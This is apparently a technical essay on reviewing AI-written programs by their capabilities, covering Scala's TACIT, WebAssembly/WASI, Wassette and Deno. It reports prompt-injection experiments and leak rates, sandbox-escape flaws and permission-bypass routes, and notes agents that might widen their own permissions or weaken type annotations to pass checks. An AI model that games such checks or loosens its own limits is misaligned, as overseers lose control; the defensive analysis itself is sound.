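Under this approach, a person reviews the agent's environment before the agent starts, and nobody has to read the code that the agent then writes. For the invoice program, the environment could be the three-line manifest in Scala form:

```scala
object Environment:
  val invoices = InvoiceFolder("/finance/invoices")
  val rates    = RateServer("rates.example")
  val summary  = SummaryFile("/finance/summary.csv")
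```

The reviewer also reads the signatures of the tools:

```scala
def readAll(f: InvoiceFolder^): Classified[List[Invoice]]
def fetch(s: RateServer^): RateTable
def save(f: SummaryFile^, text: Classified[String]): Unit
```

These signatures contain information that the original manifest didn't. The invoices come out of the folder wrapped, and `save` is the only tool that accepts wrapped data. The function `fetch` takes no text from its caller, so the agent's code can't put anything into the request for exchange rates. As long as the code behind the signatures is correct, the reviewer can conclude that the bank details won't reach `rates.example`, even without seeing how the agent computes the total.

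People have to read that code as well, but they can reuse it. Odersky and colleagues report that the shared library is about 1,000 lines of Scala and that the tool definitions for each of two customer-service settings are a few hundred. They suggest that agents could help write tool definitions, since people review them before use. Some facts don't appear in any signature. For instance, the type of the trusted model's function gives it no capabilities, but it can't rule out that the service behind the function stores what it receives.

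One signature can also undo much of the protection. The library in the paper sends only unwrapped text to the network, but the later version on Glama adds `httpPostClassified`, which sends wrapped data to any permitted server and wraps the reply. This lets an agent use an outside service on a confidential report without seeing the report. However, if nobody has limited the servers, the agent chooses the permitted ones itself, so it could apparently send a secret anywhere. Even with a limit, this function would let the invoice program post the bank details to `rates.example`. To notice this, a reviewer would have to understand what `Classified` in the parameter list allows. Odersky and colleagues describe their notation as simple and readable, but they didn't test how well reviewers understand it.

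The reviewer must also decide what to wrap. VirtusLab, a software company that works on Scala, warns against wrapping too much, because an agent's usefulness comes largely from its ability to read and understand files, emails and web pages.

### The safety experiment

To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a sample software project with a folder of secrets, including access keys, a database and confidential documents. They wrote 12 ordinary tasks, some of which required work on the secret documents, and 10 prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material an agent reads to redirect it. Pairing every task with every injection gave 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets, either openly or under a false pretext. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, each ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and once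 with them as plain text. A trial counted as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Secrets | Trials without a leak | Ordinary tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | wrapped | 131 of 131 (100%) | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | plain | 129 of 131 (98.5%) | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | wrapped | 131 of 131 (100%) | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | plain | 120 of 131 (91.6%) | 88.3% |

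With plain secrets, Claude resisted all 120 injections and leaked only twice, both times when a user gave a false pretext. MiniMax leaked in 3 of the injection trials and in 8 of the 11 trials where the user asked for secrets. Wrapping the secrets didn't make the agents less useful, since both then did more of the ordinary tasks correctly. Odersky and colleagues think Claude's low score on those tasks with plain secrets may be an artefact of their set-up, because Claude often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing.

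The trials alone are weak evidence for a guarantee. If they were independent, a true leak rate $p$ would produce no leaks in 131 trials with probability $(1-p)^{131}$, which is still 5% when $p$ is about 2.3%. They aren't independent, since they reuse the same tasks and injections. The type system is a better reason to expect no leaks, because it should stop an agent however it was persuaded. The experiment is more useful as a check that the implementation has no obvious holes. It is weaker evidence about whether the system would withstand a stronger model that searches for an obscure bug in the compiler or the library.

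Odersky and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests covering banking, office work, workplace chat and travel. They ran it with two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, for a total of 1,926 injection trials. One injection succeeded. The agent booked the hotel the user had asked for, but it also quoted hotel reviews containing text planted by the attacker, and AgentDojo counts this kind of attack as successful if certain words appear. Odersky and colleagues argue that this isn't a hole in the type system, because their policy allows public reviews to reach the user. That seems right, but it also means the types did nothing to stop an attacker from showing the user misleading advice.

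TACIT's usefulness results on AgentDojo are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The paper describes its scores as comparable to those of CaMeL, an earlier defence that labels data at run time and tracks the labels through a restricted form of Python. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and 47.6% of the workplace chat tasks, compared with 81.4% and 68.6% for CaMeL. But with Gemini, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL only 1.4%.

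### What it costs in performance

Writing Scala could also make agents worse at their tasks, since models have few examples of capture checking to learn from. Odersky and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. They ran three models on each task ten times, both with ordinary tool calls and with Scala programs. Every model did slightly better with Scala on both the airline and shop tasks, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points.

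Odersky and colleagues attribute this to the clearly structured results that the Scala functions return and to the compiler's error messages. Capabilities probably had little to do with it. The published functions, such as one that cancels a reservation given its number, have no capture sets in their signatures, so the agents could do most of this work without dealing with capabilities.

SWE-bench Lite is closer to ordinary programming. It consists of 300 real problems from GitHub that an agent has to fix by editing a codebase. MiniMax M2.5, the only model tested on it, solved 43.3% with its usual tools and 41.7% through TACIT. The difference of five problems could easily be chance, though Odersky and colleagues suspect that the library suits this work less well than a normal command line.

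Failed compilations added little delay. On τ²-bench, between 0.32% and 7.93% of programs needed a retry, depending on the model and the setting, and these programs averaged fewer than 1.4 retries each. Common mistakes included mishandling missing values and forgetting that a dollar sign can have a special meaning in Scala strings. Compiling takes less than a second once the system has warmed up, so most of the delay from a retry comes from the model writing the new version.

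### Harms outside the guarantee

Odersky and colleagues do not guarantee that an agent's results will be correct. Their guarantees also don't cover timing channels. A pure function could take longer to run when some secret fact is true, and an observer could learn the fact from the delay.

External commands are a bigger practical problem. When an agent's program starts another program, the new one runs outside safe mode, and the only remaining protection is the list of allowed commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox. Their examples of safe commands include `sbt`, Scala's main build tool, which seems too permissive. `sbt` runs whatever Scala code a project's build files contain, and a coding agent can normally edit those files. An agent that can write to the project and run `sbt` could therefore run almost any code.

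The wrapper also protects only the secrecy of data. Code can wrap any text and write it to a protected file, so an agent could overwrite the file that controls who may log in to a server. The documentation on Glama describes this risk and a setting that blocks such writes, but the setting is off by default.

### From short programs to a large codebase

TACIT checks the programs an agent runs to do its work, not the software it produces. On SWE-bench Lite, the agent used Scala to read and edit Python projects, and TACIT didn't check what the fixed projects could do when run. A reviewer would still have to read the fixes or get a manifest some other way. To review the six-hundred-line invoice program by its capture sets, the company would have to ask for the program itself to be written in safe-mode Scala.

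A short program suits safe mode because it calls one small library, runs once and is easy to rewrite if it doesn't compile. A large codebase depends on many outside libraries, each of which must either compile in safe mode or have a wrapper that somebody has checked. Scala's developers have started by adding capture checking to the standard library, according to the release notes *github scala/scala3 3.8.0-RC1*. Most other libraries are further behind. Mazur reports in *Scala 3.9 LTS released!* that about 56% of Scala 3 libraries still use version 3.3, which came out in 2023, long before safe mode existed. The new long-term version doesn't make capture checking or safe mode stable.

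Changes also spread further in a large codebase. If a shared function starts to need the network, the types of the code that uses it may have to change too. This helps reviewers, because the new capability appears as a diff in the signatures. But an AI tool could often clear the resulting type errors by replacing precise capture sets with a bare `^`. The program would compile and its types would be true, but the reviewer could no longer see from them which capabilities the code uses. Requiring a person to approve changes to the main signatures, as with Joe-E, would help prevent this. Odersky and colleagues' experiments don't show how many such changes there would be, because their agents wrote short programs against signatures that people had already fixed.

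## WebAssembly and WASI: imports as the list of what a program can do

Joe-E and Scala's safe mode each require the AI tool to write in one restricted language. WebAssembly places a similar limit on compiled programs, whatever language they were written in. It is an instruction format that compilers for C, C++, Rust, Go and other languages can produce instead of a particular processor's instructions. A program called a runtime executes it in a web browser or on a server.

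### How WebAssembly confines a program

A compiled WebAssembly file, called a module, contains instructions for doing arithmetic, calling functions, and reading and writing its own block of memory. No instruction opens a file or a network connection. W3C's *WebAssembly JavaScript Interface* explains that the core specification deliberately leaves out how a program interacts with its surroundings, and defines only an interface through which the host (the software that runs the module) can provide that interaction. A module that reads files must therefore import a function that does so, and it can't start until the host supplies one.

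The import list is part of the compiled file, and its accuracy doesn't depend on the author's honesty. Instructions identify each function by its number in the module's function list, which includes the imported functions. If that list has no function for opening a connection, the code can't call one. A reviewer can read the imports without the source code and without trusting the AI tool's description of it.

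Unlike Joe-E, WebAssembly doesn't have to forbid features such as C++'s conversion of numbers into pointers. A C++ program compiled to WebAssembly can still make up a pointer, but that pointer can only reach the module's own memory. The runtime keeps open files and other outside resources outside that memory. *The Async Component Model* (Bratschi-Kaye, 2026) describes how the program holds only a number for each resource, which the runtime looks up in a table belonging to that program. Code that guesses a different number gets either an error or a resource the program already had.

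### Worlds

A host and a program must use the same import definitions. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of these, including definitions for files, networking, clocks and random numbers.

In WASI 0.1, the import list was a poor manifest. A module might import a function that reads from an open file, but the host decided which files to open only when it started the module. WASI 0.2, released in January 2024, introduced components, which package compiled code with a typed description of everything the component imports and exports. Programmers write this description, called a world, in a language called WIT. According to WASI's *Security* page, each kind of access, such as files or networking, is a separate import, so a reader can inspect the list in the component file.

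In *WIT Worlds*, the Bytecode Alliance, an industry group that develops much of this software, describes a component that parses regular expressions (patterns for searching text). The component exports one parsing function and imports nothing, so its users can tell without seeing the code that it doesn't read their files or send their patterns to a server. It is the WebAssembly counterpart of a pure function in Scala, but it could have been compiled from any language.

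The current version is WASI 0.3, which came out on 11 June 2026 and had reached 0.3.3 by December. According to WASI's *Releases* page, most compilers and build tools still target 0.2, and many production systems use 0.1. There is no version 1.0 yet, because the standards groups haven't defined what it would require.

### The invoice program's world and its host settings

A world for the invoice program could look like this:

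```wit
package example:invoices;

world invoice-report {
  import wasi:filesystem/types@0.3.0;
  import wasi:filesystem/preopens@0.3.0;
  import wasi:http/client@0.3.0;

  export wasi:cli/run@0.3.0;
}
```

The first two imports let the program work with files, and the third lets it make web requests. The export is the function that the host calls to start the program. The compiled file also lists a few supporting interfaces, such as the one that defines a web request. If the AI tool later adds code that uses raw network sockets, the new version will have another import. A host that supplies only the interfaces above won't run that version.

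This list is much vaguer than the original three-line manifest. It doesn't identify the folder, and a program that reads invoices has the same file imports as one that deletes them. It doesn't identify the server either. The HTTP interface has one function for making requests:

```wit
send: async func(request: request) -> result<response, error-code>;
```

The program puts the address into the request while it runs, so the type is the same for `rates.example` and for a stranger's server. The host has to settle these details. Wassette, a Microsoft runtime for AI agents' tools, keeps them in a policy file. In the format that Microsoft's *Managing Permissions* documents, the invoice program's policy would be:

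```yaml
version: "1.0"
description: "Invoice program"
permissions:
  storage:
    allow:
      - uri: "fs:///finance/invoices/**"
        access: ["read"]
      - uri: "fs:///finance/report/**"
        access: ["read", "write"]
  network:
    allow:
      - host: "rates.example"
```

A reviewer needs both lists. The world reliably but only coarsely records the kinds of access the program could use. The policy is more specific, but it sits outside the program, and someone can loosen it without changing any code. If the policy allowed every server, the next version of the invoice program could start sending the bank details to a new one, and the capability diff would be empty because neither list had changed.

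Neither list covers every resource a program can use up. Even a request for random numbers can make the host set aside memory, and this could exhaust the machine if the amount is large enough. Wasmtime, the Bytecode Alliance's runtime, added limits on this memory use in February 2026, but they are off by default so that existing programs keep working, according to the release notes, *github bytecodealliance/wasmtime v41.0.4* (2026).

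### Preopened directories

Before a WASI program starts, the host opens certain folders, called preopened directories, and passes them to the program. The program can then name files only within those folders, and doesn't normally open files by their full paths. The Unix command `cat < foo.txt` follows the same pattern, since the shell opens the file and passes it to `cat`. A program with the file imports but no preopened directories can't reach any files.

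The host grants access by folder, so the policy above gives the summary its own folder, `/finance/report/`. If the host had preopened `/finance/` to let the program write `summary.csv` there, the program would also have gained access to the payroll folder.

In Wasmtime, a host sets permissions separately for a folder (whether the program may add, rename or delete entries) and for the files inside it (whether the program may change their contents). Both should be read-only for the invoices folder. However, according to an advisory in GitLab's database, Wasmtime's command-line tool always grants full permissions on the files. A company that ran the invoice program with that tool would therefore grant more than `read /finance/invoices/`. To enforce the original manifest, it would need to write a small host program or use one that allows finer settings.

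### Using one component to limit another

All the code in a component, including any libraries compiled into it, shares the component's imports. In WASI 0.2, code had to pass a network handle into each call that opened a connection, which is close to the object-capability style. WASI 0.3 removes the handle, and the host grants network access to the component as a whole. This makes programs simpler to write, but if the invoice parser and the code that fetches exchange rates are in the same component, the parser can use the network just as easily.

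To separate the two, the company can split the program. Components can supply each other's imports, an arrangement called composition:

```wit
package example:invoices;

interface rates {
  record rate { currency: string, per-euro: f64 }
  today: async func() -> result<list<rate>>;
}

world rate-client {
  import wasi:http/client@0.3.0;
  export rates;
}

world invoice-report {
  import wasi:filesystem/types@0.3.0;
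  import wasi:filesystem/preopens@0.3.0;
  import rates;
  export wasi:cli/run@0.3.0;
}
```

The component that reads invoices can no longer make web requests. It can only call `today`, which takes no arguments, and it shares no memory with the component that talks to the server, so it cannot pass that component a customer's bank details. A reviewer can conclude this from the worlds and the wiring between them, even if the AI tool wrote both components and one of them is malicious. A malicious rate client could still return false exchange rates, and it could learn something from how often the other component calls it.

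Composition also allows attenuation, as with Joe-E's wrappers. A component can import and export the same HTTP interface but forward only the requests addressed to `rates.example`. The program behind it needs no changes. A component in the middle can also change what passes through it. In TartanLlama's example, a component takes in cats that always fail at tricks and passes them on wrapped as cats that always succeed. Someone therefore has to review the filter's code.

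This kind of filter was harder to build before 2026. In WASI 0.2, components couldn't be composed with one another if they used streaming or asynchronous calls, which let a program do other work while it waits for a reply. Bytecode Alliance's *WASI 0.3* explains that the new version fixes this by having the host schedule the waiting for all components. But the combined program's outer import list would still include both files and HTTP, so a reviewer who read only that list would miss the separation between the components inside.

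### Imports that the program doesn't need

WASI's standard worlds bundle many kinds of access. The world for command-line programs includes files, environment variables (settings that often hold passwords), text input and output, clocks, random numbers and network sockets. A program that adds up the sizes of files in a folder could target this world, although it wouldn't need the sockets. The standard world for web servers includes an interface for making outgoing requests, even though some servers only answer incoming ones.

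A language's standard library can have the same effect. Python programs need an interpreter and a library of modules, and *PEP 816* observes that the WASI version determines which of those modules can work. An interpreter built to support all of them needs all of their imports. A ten-line script packaged with it could therefore have the same import list as a web crawler. The list would be complete but far from tight, so the reviewer couldn't use it to tell the two programs apart.

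Some of these extra imports do little harm. File imports are useless without a preopened directory, and a host can supply a network interface that refuses every connection. But the reviewer has to check the host's settings to find out which imports matter, and a long list of harmless imports makes a dangerous one easier to overlook.

A better approach is for a person to write the narrow world first and make the build fail if the component doesn't fit it. The AI tool would then have to avoid library features that bring in extra imports, or ask a person to change the world. Docs.rs' *Crate wit_component* documents tools that extract the WIT description from a compiled file and check whether a component conforms to a given world. The check should use the component's own imports, because a host may offer more than any one program uses. Wasmtime developer Alex Crichton confirmed this in reply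 to a question from Goodman (2024), in *Component model imports/exports vs worlds*.

### When the runtime is wrong

An import list limits a program only if the runtime enforces the boundary correctly. In *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), the Bytecode Alliance announced fixes for 12 flaws in Wasmtime, three times as many as in all of 2025. Two were critical and could let a program reach memory outside its sandbox, but neither affected the most common set-up, which uses Wasmtime's main compiler, Cranelift, on x86-64 processors. The developers found 11 of the 12 flaws, including both critical ones, during a three-week search with AI tools.

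One of the critical flaws was in a part of Cranelift that researchers had formally verified by proving its translation rules correct. The proof covered an older version of the compiler; developers introduced the bug later, and nobody had updated the mathematical model to match. With an updated model, the verification flagged the bug.

That search concentrated on the compilers and the core of the runtime. Several later flaws were in the code that implements WASI's file access:

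- In June, OSV's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026) described a way for a program to get around a host's ban on writing to files. It affected hosts that made the files read-only but still let the program change the folder.
- In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58494* (2026) reported that a program could overwrite files the host had exposed as read-only, because Wasmtime skipped a check when it linked or renamed them.
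- A flaw fixed in later releases mishandled certain paths and could let a program escape from its folders. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) rates it 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

A mistake in the compiler can affect even a component with no imports, such as the regular-expression parser, and could make any manifest false, but a mistake in the file code matters only to programs that can use files. Removing imports that a program doesn't need therefore also protects against some of the runtime's own bugs.

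The trusted base for a WebAssembly manifest includes the runtime's compiler, its implementation of each WASI interface and the host's settings. It doesn't include the compiler that turned the program's source code into WebAssembly, since the runtime confines whatever that compiler produces. A company can therefore let an AI tool choose its own language, libraries and build tools without trusting them to enforce the boundary. But the company has to install runtime updates promptly, because the April search took a small team a few weeks and attackers can use AI tools to search the same public code.

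### Wassette: AI agents' tools as components

Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) presents Wassette as a way for agents to find and run new tools safely. An agent downloads a component from an online registry. Wassette runs it in Wasmtime and offers its exported functions to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, which TACIT also uses. Ordinary tools for this protocol run with all the permissions of the program that hosts them, but each Wassette component has its own policy, which denies all access to files, servers and environment variables by default.

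In Microsoft's demonstration, a user asks GitHub Copilot to summarise a blog post, using a downloaded component that fetches web pages. The component can't contact any site yet, so Copilot asks the user to let the component contact `opensource.microsoft.com`. After the user agrees, the component fetches the page, but it still can't contact other sites.

Microsoft recommends granting permissions through the agent. The user writes a request in ordinary language, the agent calls a built-in tool such as `grant-network-permission`, and Wassette updates the policy file. This is convenient, but the agent is then writing the list that is supposed to limit its tools. Microsoft also says that agents sometimes need prompting when a component lacks access, and suggests typing "please fix the permission errors". An agent could satisfy that request by granting much more than the task needs. For the invoice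 program, it might clear every error by allowing `fs:///finance/**`.

The documentation advises users to avoid wildcards and grant only the sites that a component needs. But its list of commonly used sites includes `*.amazonaws.com`, which covers storage that any Amazon customer can rent. A component with this permission could send data to an attacker's account while contacting only approved sites.

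A company can take the granting tools away from the agent. Wassette's *Changelog* lists a setting from November 2025 that turns off all the built-in tools, so a person has to manage policies through the command line or by editing the files. A coding agent that can run commands or edit files on the same machine may still be able to change the policies. The same release added instructions for agents to use the granting tools instead of editing policy files by hand, which suggests that some agents had been doing so. The policy can serve as the review surface only if the agent can't change it without a person's approval.

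Wassette's enforcement of a policy also depends on the version of Wasmtime inside it. Wassette 0.4.0, from February 2026, uses Wasmtime 38.0.4. One of April's critical flaws, which affects ARM processors, entered Wasmtime in version 32, and RustSec's *Miscompiled guest heap access enables sandbox escape on aarch64 Cranelift* (2026) does not list 38.0.4 among the patched versions. On an ARM machine, Wassette 0.4.0 might therefore fail to enforce even a strict, accurate policy file.

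## Deno: permissions granted to a whole process

A WASI world lists only kinds of access, so a reviewer has to look in the host's settings for the actual folders and servers. Deno, which runs JavaScript and its typed variant TypeScript outside the browser, lets a user put the kinds of access and the specific folders and servers in one list. *Secure by Default?* (Theobald, 2026) describes it as a second attempt by Ryan Dahl, who co-founded the older and more popular Node.js. A script and its libraries run with the user's full authority under Node.js, but under Deno they start with no general access to files, the network, environment variables or other programs. According to Deno's developers, LM Studio, an app for running language models on one's own computer, already uses Deno to run the JavaScript that those models write.

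### How Deno checks a call

Suppose code calls `Deno.readTextFile("/finance/invoices/0412.txt")`. The JavaScript engine can't open files, so it passes the call to Deno's runtime. The runtime checks the request against the program's permissions before it calls the operating system to open the file. The same check applies to libraries and to any code the program downloads or generates as it runs.

For the invoice program, the three lines of the original manifest become three flags:

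```sh
deno run --no-prompt \
  --allow-read=/finance/invoices \
  --allow-net=rates.example \
  --allow-write=/finance/summary.csv \
  invoices.ts
```

The program can write to the summary without getting access to the folder around it. WASI's preopened directories don't allow this. A flag with no value is much broader. For example, `--allow-net` on its own lets the program connect to any server. `--deny` flags override the others. `-A` grants every permission, which turns the sandbox off.

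If the user runs a program in a terminal without `--no-prompt` and a permission is missing, Deno pauses and prompts the user to allow the request, refuse it, or press `A` to allow every request of that type. Pressing `A` can therefore open the whole network to a program that requested access to one server. With prompts off, the call fails with an error. A company that wants the flags to serve as a reviewed manifest should turn prompts off, since otherwise whoever runs the program can grant permissions that weren't reviewed.

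Some libraries try to read settings they don't need. Deno 2.6 added flags that make chosen files or environment variables appear not to exist. A library that can handle a missing setting will then run without permission to read it.

Long commands are awkward to review, and they can easily get separated from the code. Since version 2.5, from September 2025, Deno has also accepted permissions from a project's configuration file, `deno.json`:

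```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "default": {
      "read": ["/finance/invoices"],
      "net": ["rates.example"],
      "write": ["/finance/summary.csv"]
    }
  }
}
```

The command is then just `deno run --no-prompt -P invoices.ts`. If the AI tool adds `files.example` to the `net` line, the change appears in the pull request as a capability diff.

Deno's developers warn that a script could edit `deno.json` to raise its own permissions, so Deno ignores the permission list in that file unless the user passes `-P`. The invoice program can't edit the file because it can write only to the summary, but the coding agent usually can, so a person should have to approve any change, as with Wassette's policy file. A person should also have to approve changes to the commands that start the program, which can be stored in `deno.json`, because a command with `-A` in place of `-P` bypasses the list.

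Version 2.6 also introduced an experimental permission broker, a separate program that grants or denies permissions in place of the flags. Deno's *Security and permissions* explains that the runtime sends the broker a message for every check and waits for "allow" or "deny". If the connection fails, Deno stops the program. A company could write a broker with rules that flags can't express, such as allowing reads only during a nightly run. But each message identifies only the process, the time, the type of permission and sometimes the resource. It doesn't identify the library that made the call, so the broker can't give the invoice parser fewer permissions than the code that fetches exchange rates.

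### The log of permission checks

Deno can also record every permission check, whether it allows the access or refuses it. The user turns this on by setting the variable `DENO_AUDIT_PERMISSIONS` to the path of a log file. For the invoice program, part of the log might read:

```json
{"v":1,"datetime":"2026-12-01T06:00:02Z","permission":"read","value":"/finance/invoices/0412.txt"}
{"v":1,"datetime":"2026-12-01T06:00:03Z","permission":"env","value":"AWS_SECRET_KEY"}
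```

The `v` field gives the version of the log format. The second entry shows an attempt to read an access key for Amazon's cloud service, which a program that totals invoices has no reason to do. The entries don't show whether an attempt succeeded, so the reader has to compare them with the flags to find out. Deno's *Permissions* describes another setting, `DENO_TRACE_PERMISSIONS`, that adds a stack trace to each entry. The trace lists the function calls that led to the check and can show which library was responsible. Deno leaves traces off by default because they slow programs down.

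A company could draft a tight manifest by running the program on sample invoices and granting only the access that appears in the log. But the log covers only code that ran. If the program contacts a backup server when `rates.example` is down, a short test probably won't show it. Such an omission does limited harm, because Deno would block the connection and the program would fail. The test run itself can also be dangerous. The example in Deno's release notes uses `-A`, which for unreviewed code would be safe only on a machine with nothing to steal or damage.

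### One set of permissions per thread

Deno applies its permissions to a thread, which is a single sequence of running instructions. An ordinary JavaScript program has one thread, so all its code has the same permissions. The library that parses invoices therefore has every permission the invoice program has, including permission to connect to `rates.example`.

This is still a large improvement on Node.js. In September 2025, attackers compromised more than 40 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and their code searched computers for access keys to upload. Deno's developers think it probably ran from an installation script, which Deno doesn't run by default. If similar code had reached the invoice program through a library, the three flags would have stopped it from reading keys stored elsewhere on the disk or connecting to the attackers' server. It could still have sent the invoices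 to `rates.example`. The Joe-E and WASI versions can prevent that by not giving the parser access to the connection.

A Deno program can get some of this separation by starting a worker, which runs code on another thread with its own permissions. The parser could run in a worker that can read the invoices folder but can't use the network. Deno still marks worker permissions as unstable, so they may change. A reviewer would also have to look for them in the program's code, since the permissions in `deno.json` apply to the whole program.

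A program can also give up permissions while it runs. The invoice program could fetch the exchange rates first and then drop its network access:

```ts
const today = await fetchRates();
await Deno.permissions.revoke({ name: "net" });
const parser = await import("./parser.ts");
```

The order matters because a JavaScript library can run code as soon as a program imports it. A malicious parser imported at the top of the file could read the invoices and send them before the program gave up network access. Even with the right order, data can leak, because Deno lets programs keep data between runs in built-in storage without a write permission. The parser could save the bank details there, and a second malicious library could send them to `rates.example` at the start of the next run.

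### Why subprocesses and native libraries amount to full access

The flag `--allow-run` lets a program start other programs, called subprocesses, and `--allow-ffi` lets it load native libraries, which contain compiled machine code. Deno's developers tell users to treat both flags as equivalent to `--allow-all` when deciding whether to trust a program.

A subprocess doesn't go through the parent program's permission checks. If the invoice program could start `curl`, a common tool for transferring data, `curl` could contact any server, regardless of the network flag. A program allowed to start `deno` can start a second copy with `-A`. A native library runs inside the Deno process, but its machine code can open a file directly through the operating system, bypassing Deno's permission checks.

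Deno's documentation recommends limiting `--allow-run` to specific trusted programs, with `--allow-run=git` as an example. As with `sbt` in TACIT, this helps less than it seems to, because Git can run other commands. A program allowed to write to the folder that holds a permitted executable can also replace the executable with its own code and then run it. A reviewer therefore has to judge the lines of a Deno manifest together, and know that an entry for one harmless-looking tool may let the program do everything the user can.

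### Leaks from one permission to another

Deno once told developers on its website that they no longer needed to audit their dependencies, because they could run a program and see what access it required. This is close to the argument for reviewing manifests instead of code. *Welcome to Jurassic Park*, a study AlHamdan and Staicu presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, concluded that Deno had only partly kept this promise.

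They began by collecting known attacks on Node.js from ten years of conference papers and trying them on Deno. Deno had fewer weaknesses. It had no installation scripts for attackers to use, and its runtime is written in Rust, which rules out many memory errors. The permissions also limited attacks that run system commands or read files outside a folder, but they didn't help against attacks that need no permission, such as an input that makes a badly written text search run almost forever.

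AlHamdan and Staicu then looked for ways around the permissions. They use the term "shadow permissions" for powers that a user unknowingly grants as part of a broader permission. Many of these come from special operating-system files. Linux exposes a program's environment variables as a file, so a program that could read every file could also read the variables, without the permission meant to protect them. Write access is more dangerous, because a program that can write anywhere can alter a script that the system later runs outside Deno. They consider unrestricted write access equivalent, in most cases, to no permission system.

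Static imports caused another leak. These are the lines in a source file that name the other files it needs, and in Deno they can contain web addresses. Deno fetched those files before the program started, without checking the program's network permission. A web address can carry data, so a program with permission to read and write files could put a secret into an import line in its own source code. The next time the program ran, Deno would send the secret to the attacker's server.

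Symbolic links undermined even narrow permissions because Deno checked a link's location but not its target. For example, a user might download a project and give it access only to its own `cache` folder. If the project's author had put a link to the root of the file system in that folder, the program could reach the rest of the disk.

Deno's flags identify resources by name, and programs request them by name, as `cp` does in Miller and Shapiro's example. A permission can therefore fail whenever a name leads to something the user didn't expect. In AlHamdan and Staicu's example, if a user allows a domain that an attacker controls, the attacker can point the domain at a machine on the user's own network.

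They reported the import problem and the shadow permissions to Deno's developers in early 2023. After a friendly exchange, the developers stopped replying. At the end of that year, the researchers took the same findings and the problem with links to a security company, Snyk, and two advisories followed:

- CVE-2024-21487, of high severity, concerns symbolic links.
- CVE-2024-21486, of moderate severity, concerns static imports. OSV's *GHSA-jv4x-jv3h-qff5* (2025) lists it as fixed in Deno 2.0.0.

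A separate advisory in May 2024 covered the operating-system files. OSV's *CVE-2024-34346* (2024) rates the problem 8.4 out of 10 for severity. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-34346 deno* (2024) credits several analysts, including Staicu, with reporting it.

### What 5,400 packages asked for

The leaks matter most when users grant broad permissions, so AlHamdan and Staicu measured how broad the recommended permissions were. In November 2022, they downloaded the latest versions of packages from deno.land, then Deno's main registry, and studied the 5,400 that had a code repository. They searched each package's README file for the permissions its developers told users to grant. They also checked 50 packages with documented permissions by hand and found no errors.

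Only 1,123 packages, or 21%, documented any permissions. Of these, 53 used fine-grained permissions, which name a particular file, server or other resource, and 33 told users to allow everything. The researchers attribute the preference for broad permissions to the command line, where a precise list could need tens or even hundreds of arguments. At the time, `deno.json` had no permission list.

They also searched the source code for calls to 103 built-in functions that trigger a permission check, first in each package alone and then with its dependencies included. The table gives the number of packages in each group:

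| Permission | README asks for broad access | README names resources | Calls in own code | Calls once dependencies count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | 409 | 36 | 1,491 | 2,743 |
| Write files | 246 | 30 | 1,031 | 2,729 |
| Environment variables | 177 | 18 | 574 | 2,729 |
| Start other programs | 148 | 12 | 532 | 2,713 |
| Network | 385 | 29 | 237 | 2,714 |
| Native libraries | 16 | 0 | 42 | 139 |

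The network row has the most striking increase, from 237 packages to 2,714 when dependencies are included. The count covers calls that appear anywhere in the code, and AlHamdan and Staicu acknowledge that a package may never use the parts of a dependency that contain them. The increase therefore doesn't establish that a developer who read only a package's own code would miss most of its network access when it runs. In five very different categories, the totals with dependencies all lie between 2,713 and 2,743. The most likely explanation is that the same packages use a few popular libraries, such as Deno's standard library, that contain calls of many kinds. A package that uses such a library only to format dates would count as using the network.

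The method probably also misses some calls. At least 385 packages requested network access in their README files, but the search found network calls in only 237. Some of the others may have used the network only through a dependency, or requested a permission they didn't need. The search may also have missed `fetch`, the usual JavaScript function for web requests, because it looked for functions specific to Deno. It also couldn't detect calls in code that a program generates while running. The figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the packages do.

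The study is also weaker evidence of current practice than of practice in 2022, because the packages predate permission lists in `deno.json` and the spread of coding agents. README files show the permissions developers recommended, which may differ from those users granted, and AlHamdan and Staicu call for studies of actual users.

Two of their examples show why an accurate list is hard to write even for an honest package. `cliffy`, a library for asking users questions in a terminal, needs permission to read files only if the developer turns on file suggestions, and its documentation didn't mention this. `open`, which opens web pages in the user's browser, worked on Windows with permission to start other programs. On Linux it also needed to read files, because one of its dependencies checked which version of Linux was running. A company that tested only on Windows would have written a list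 that failed on its Linux server.

AlHamdan and Staicu also found that a package's code could easily change while its permission list stayed the same. The packages and their dependencies came from 10,544 web addresses on 21 domains, and 13% of the addresses didn't specify a version. Of the packages, 807 had at least one dependency from a domain where authors could alter a version after publishing it. One domain had expired and was for sale, so a buyer could have replaced the three packages on it and affected up to 12 others that depended on them. Deno's developers bought the domain after the researchers told them about it.

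Anyone who changed a dependency's code would get all the permissions users had already granted, and the capability diff would be empty. Deno's lock file protects against this by recording a hash (a short fingerprint) of each dependency. With `--frozen`, Deno stops with an error if a dependency no longer matches its recorded hash.

### What Deno has changed since

The researchers recommended a manifest file, permission checks for imports, a fix for symbolic links, limits on access to sensitive system files, and separate permissions for separate parts of a program. Deno has fully adopted some of these and only partly adopted others.

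The permission sets in `deno.json` serve as Deno's manifest. AlHamdan and Staicu wanted a manifest that gives each module its own permissions, as per-package policies do in some other JavaScript tools, but Deno's has one list for the whole program. Giving parts of a program different permissions still requires workers.

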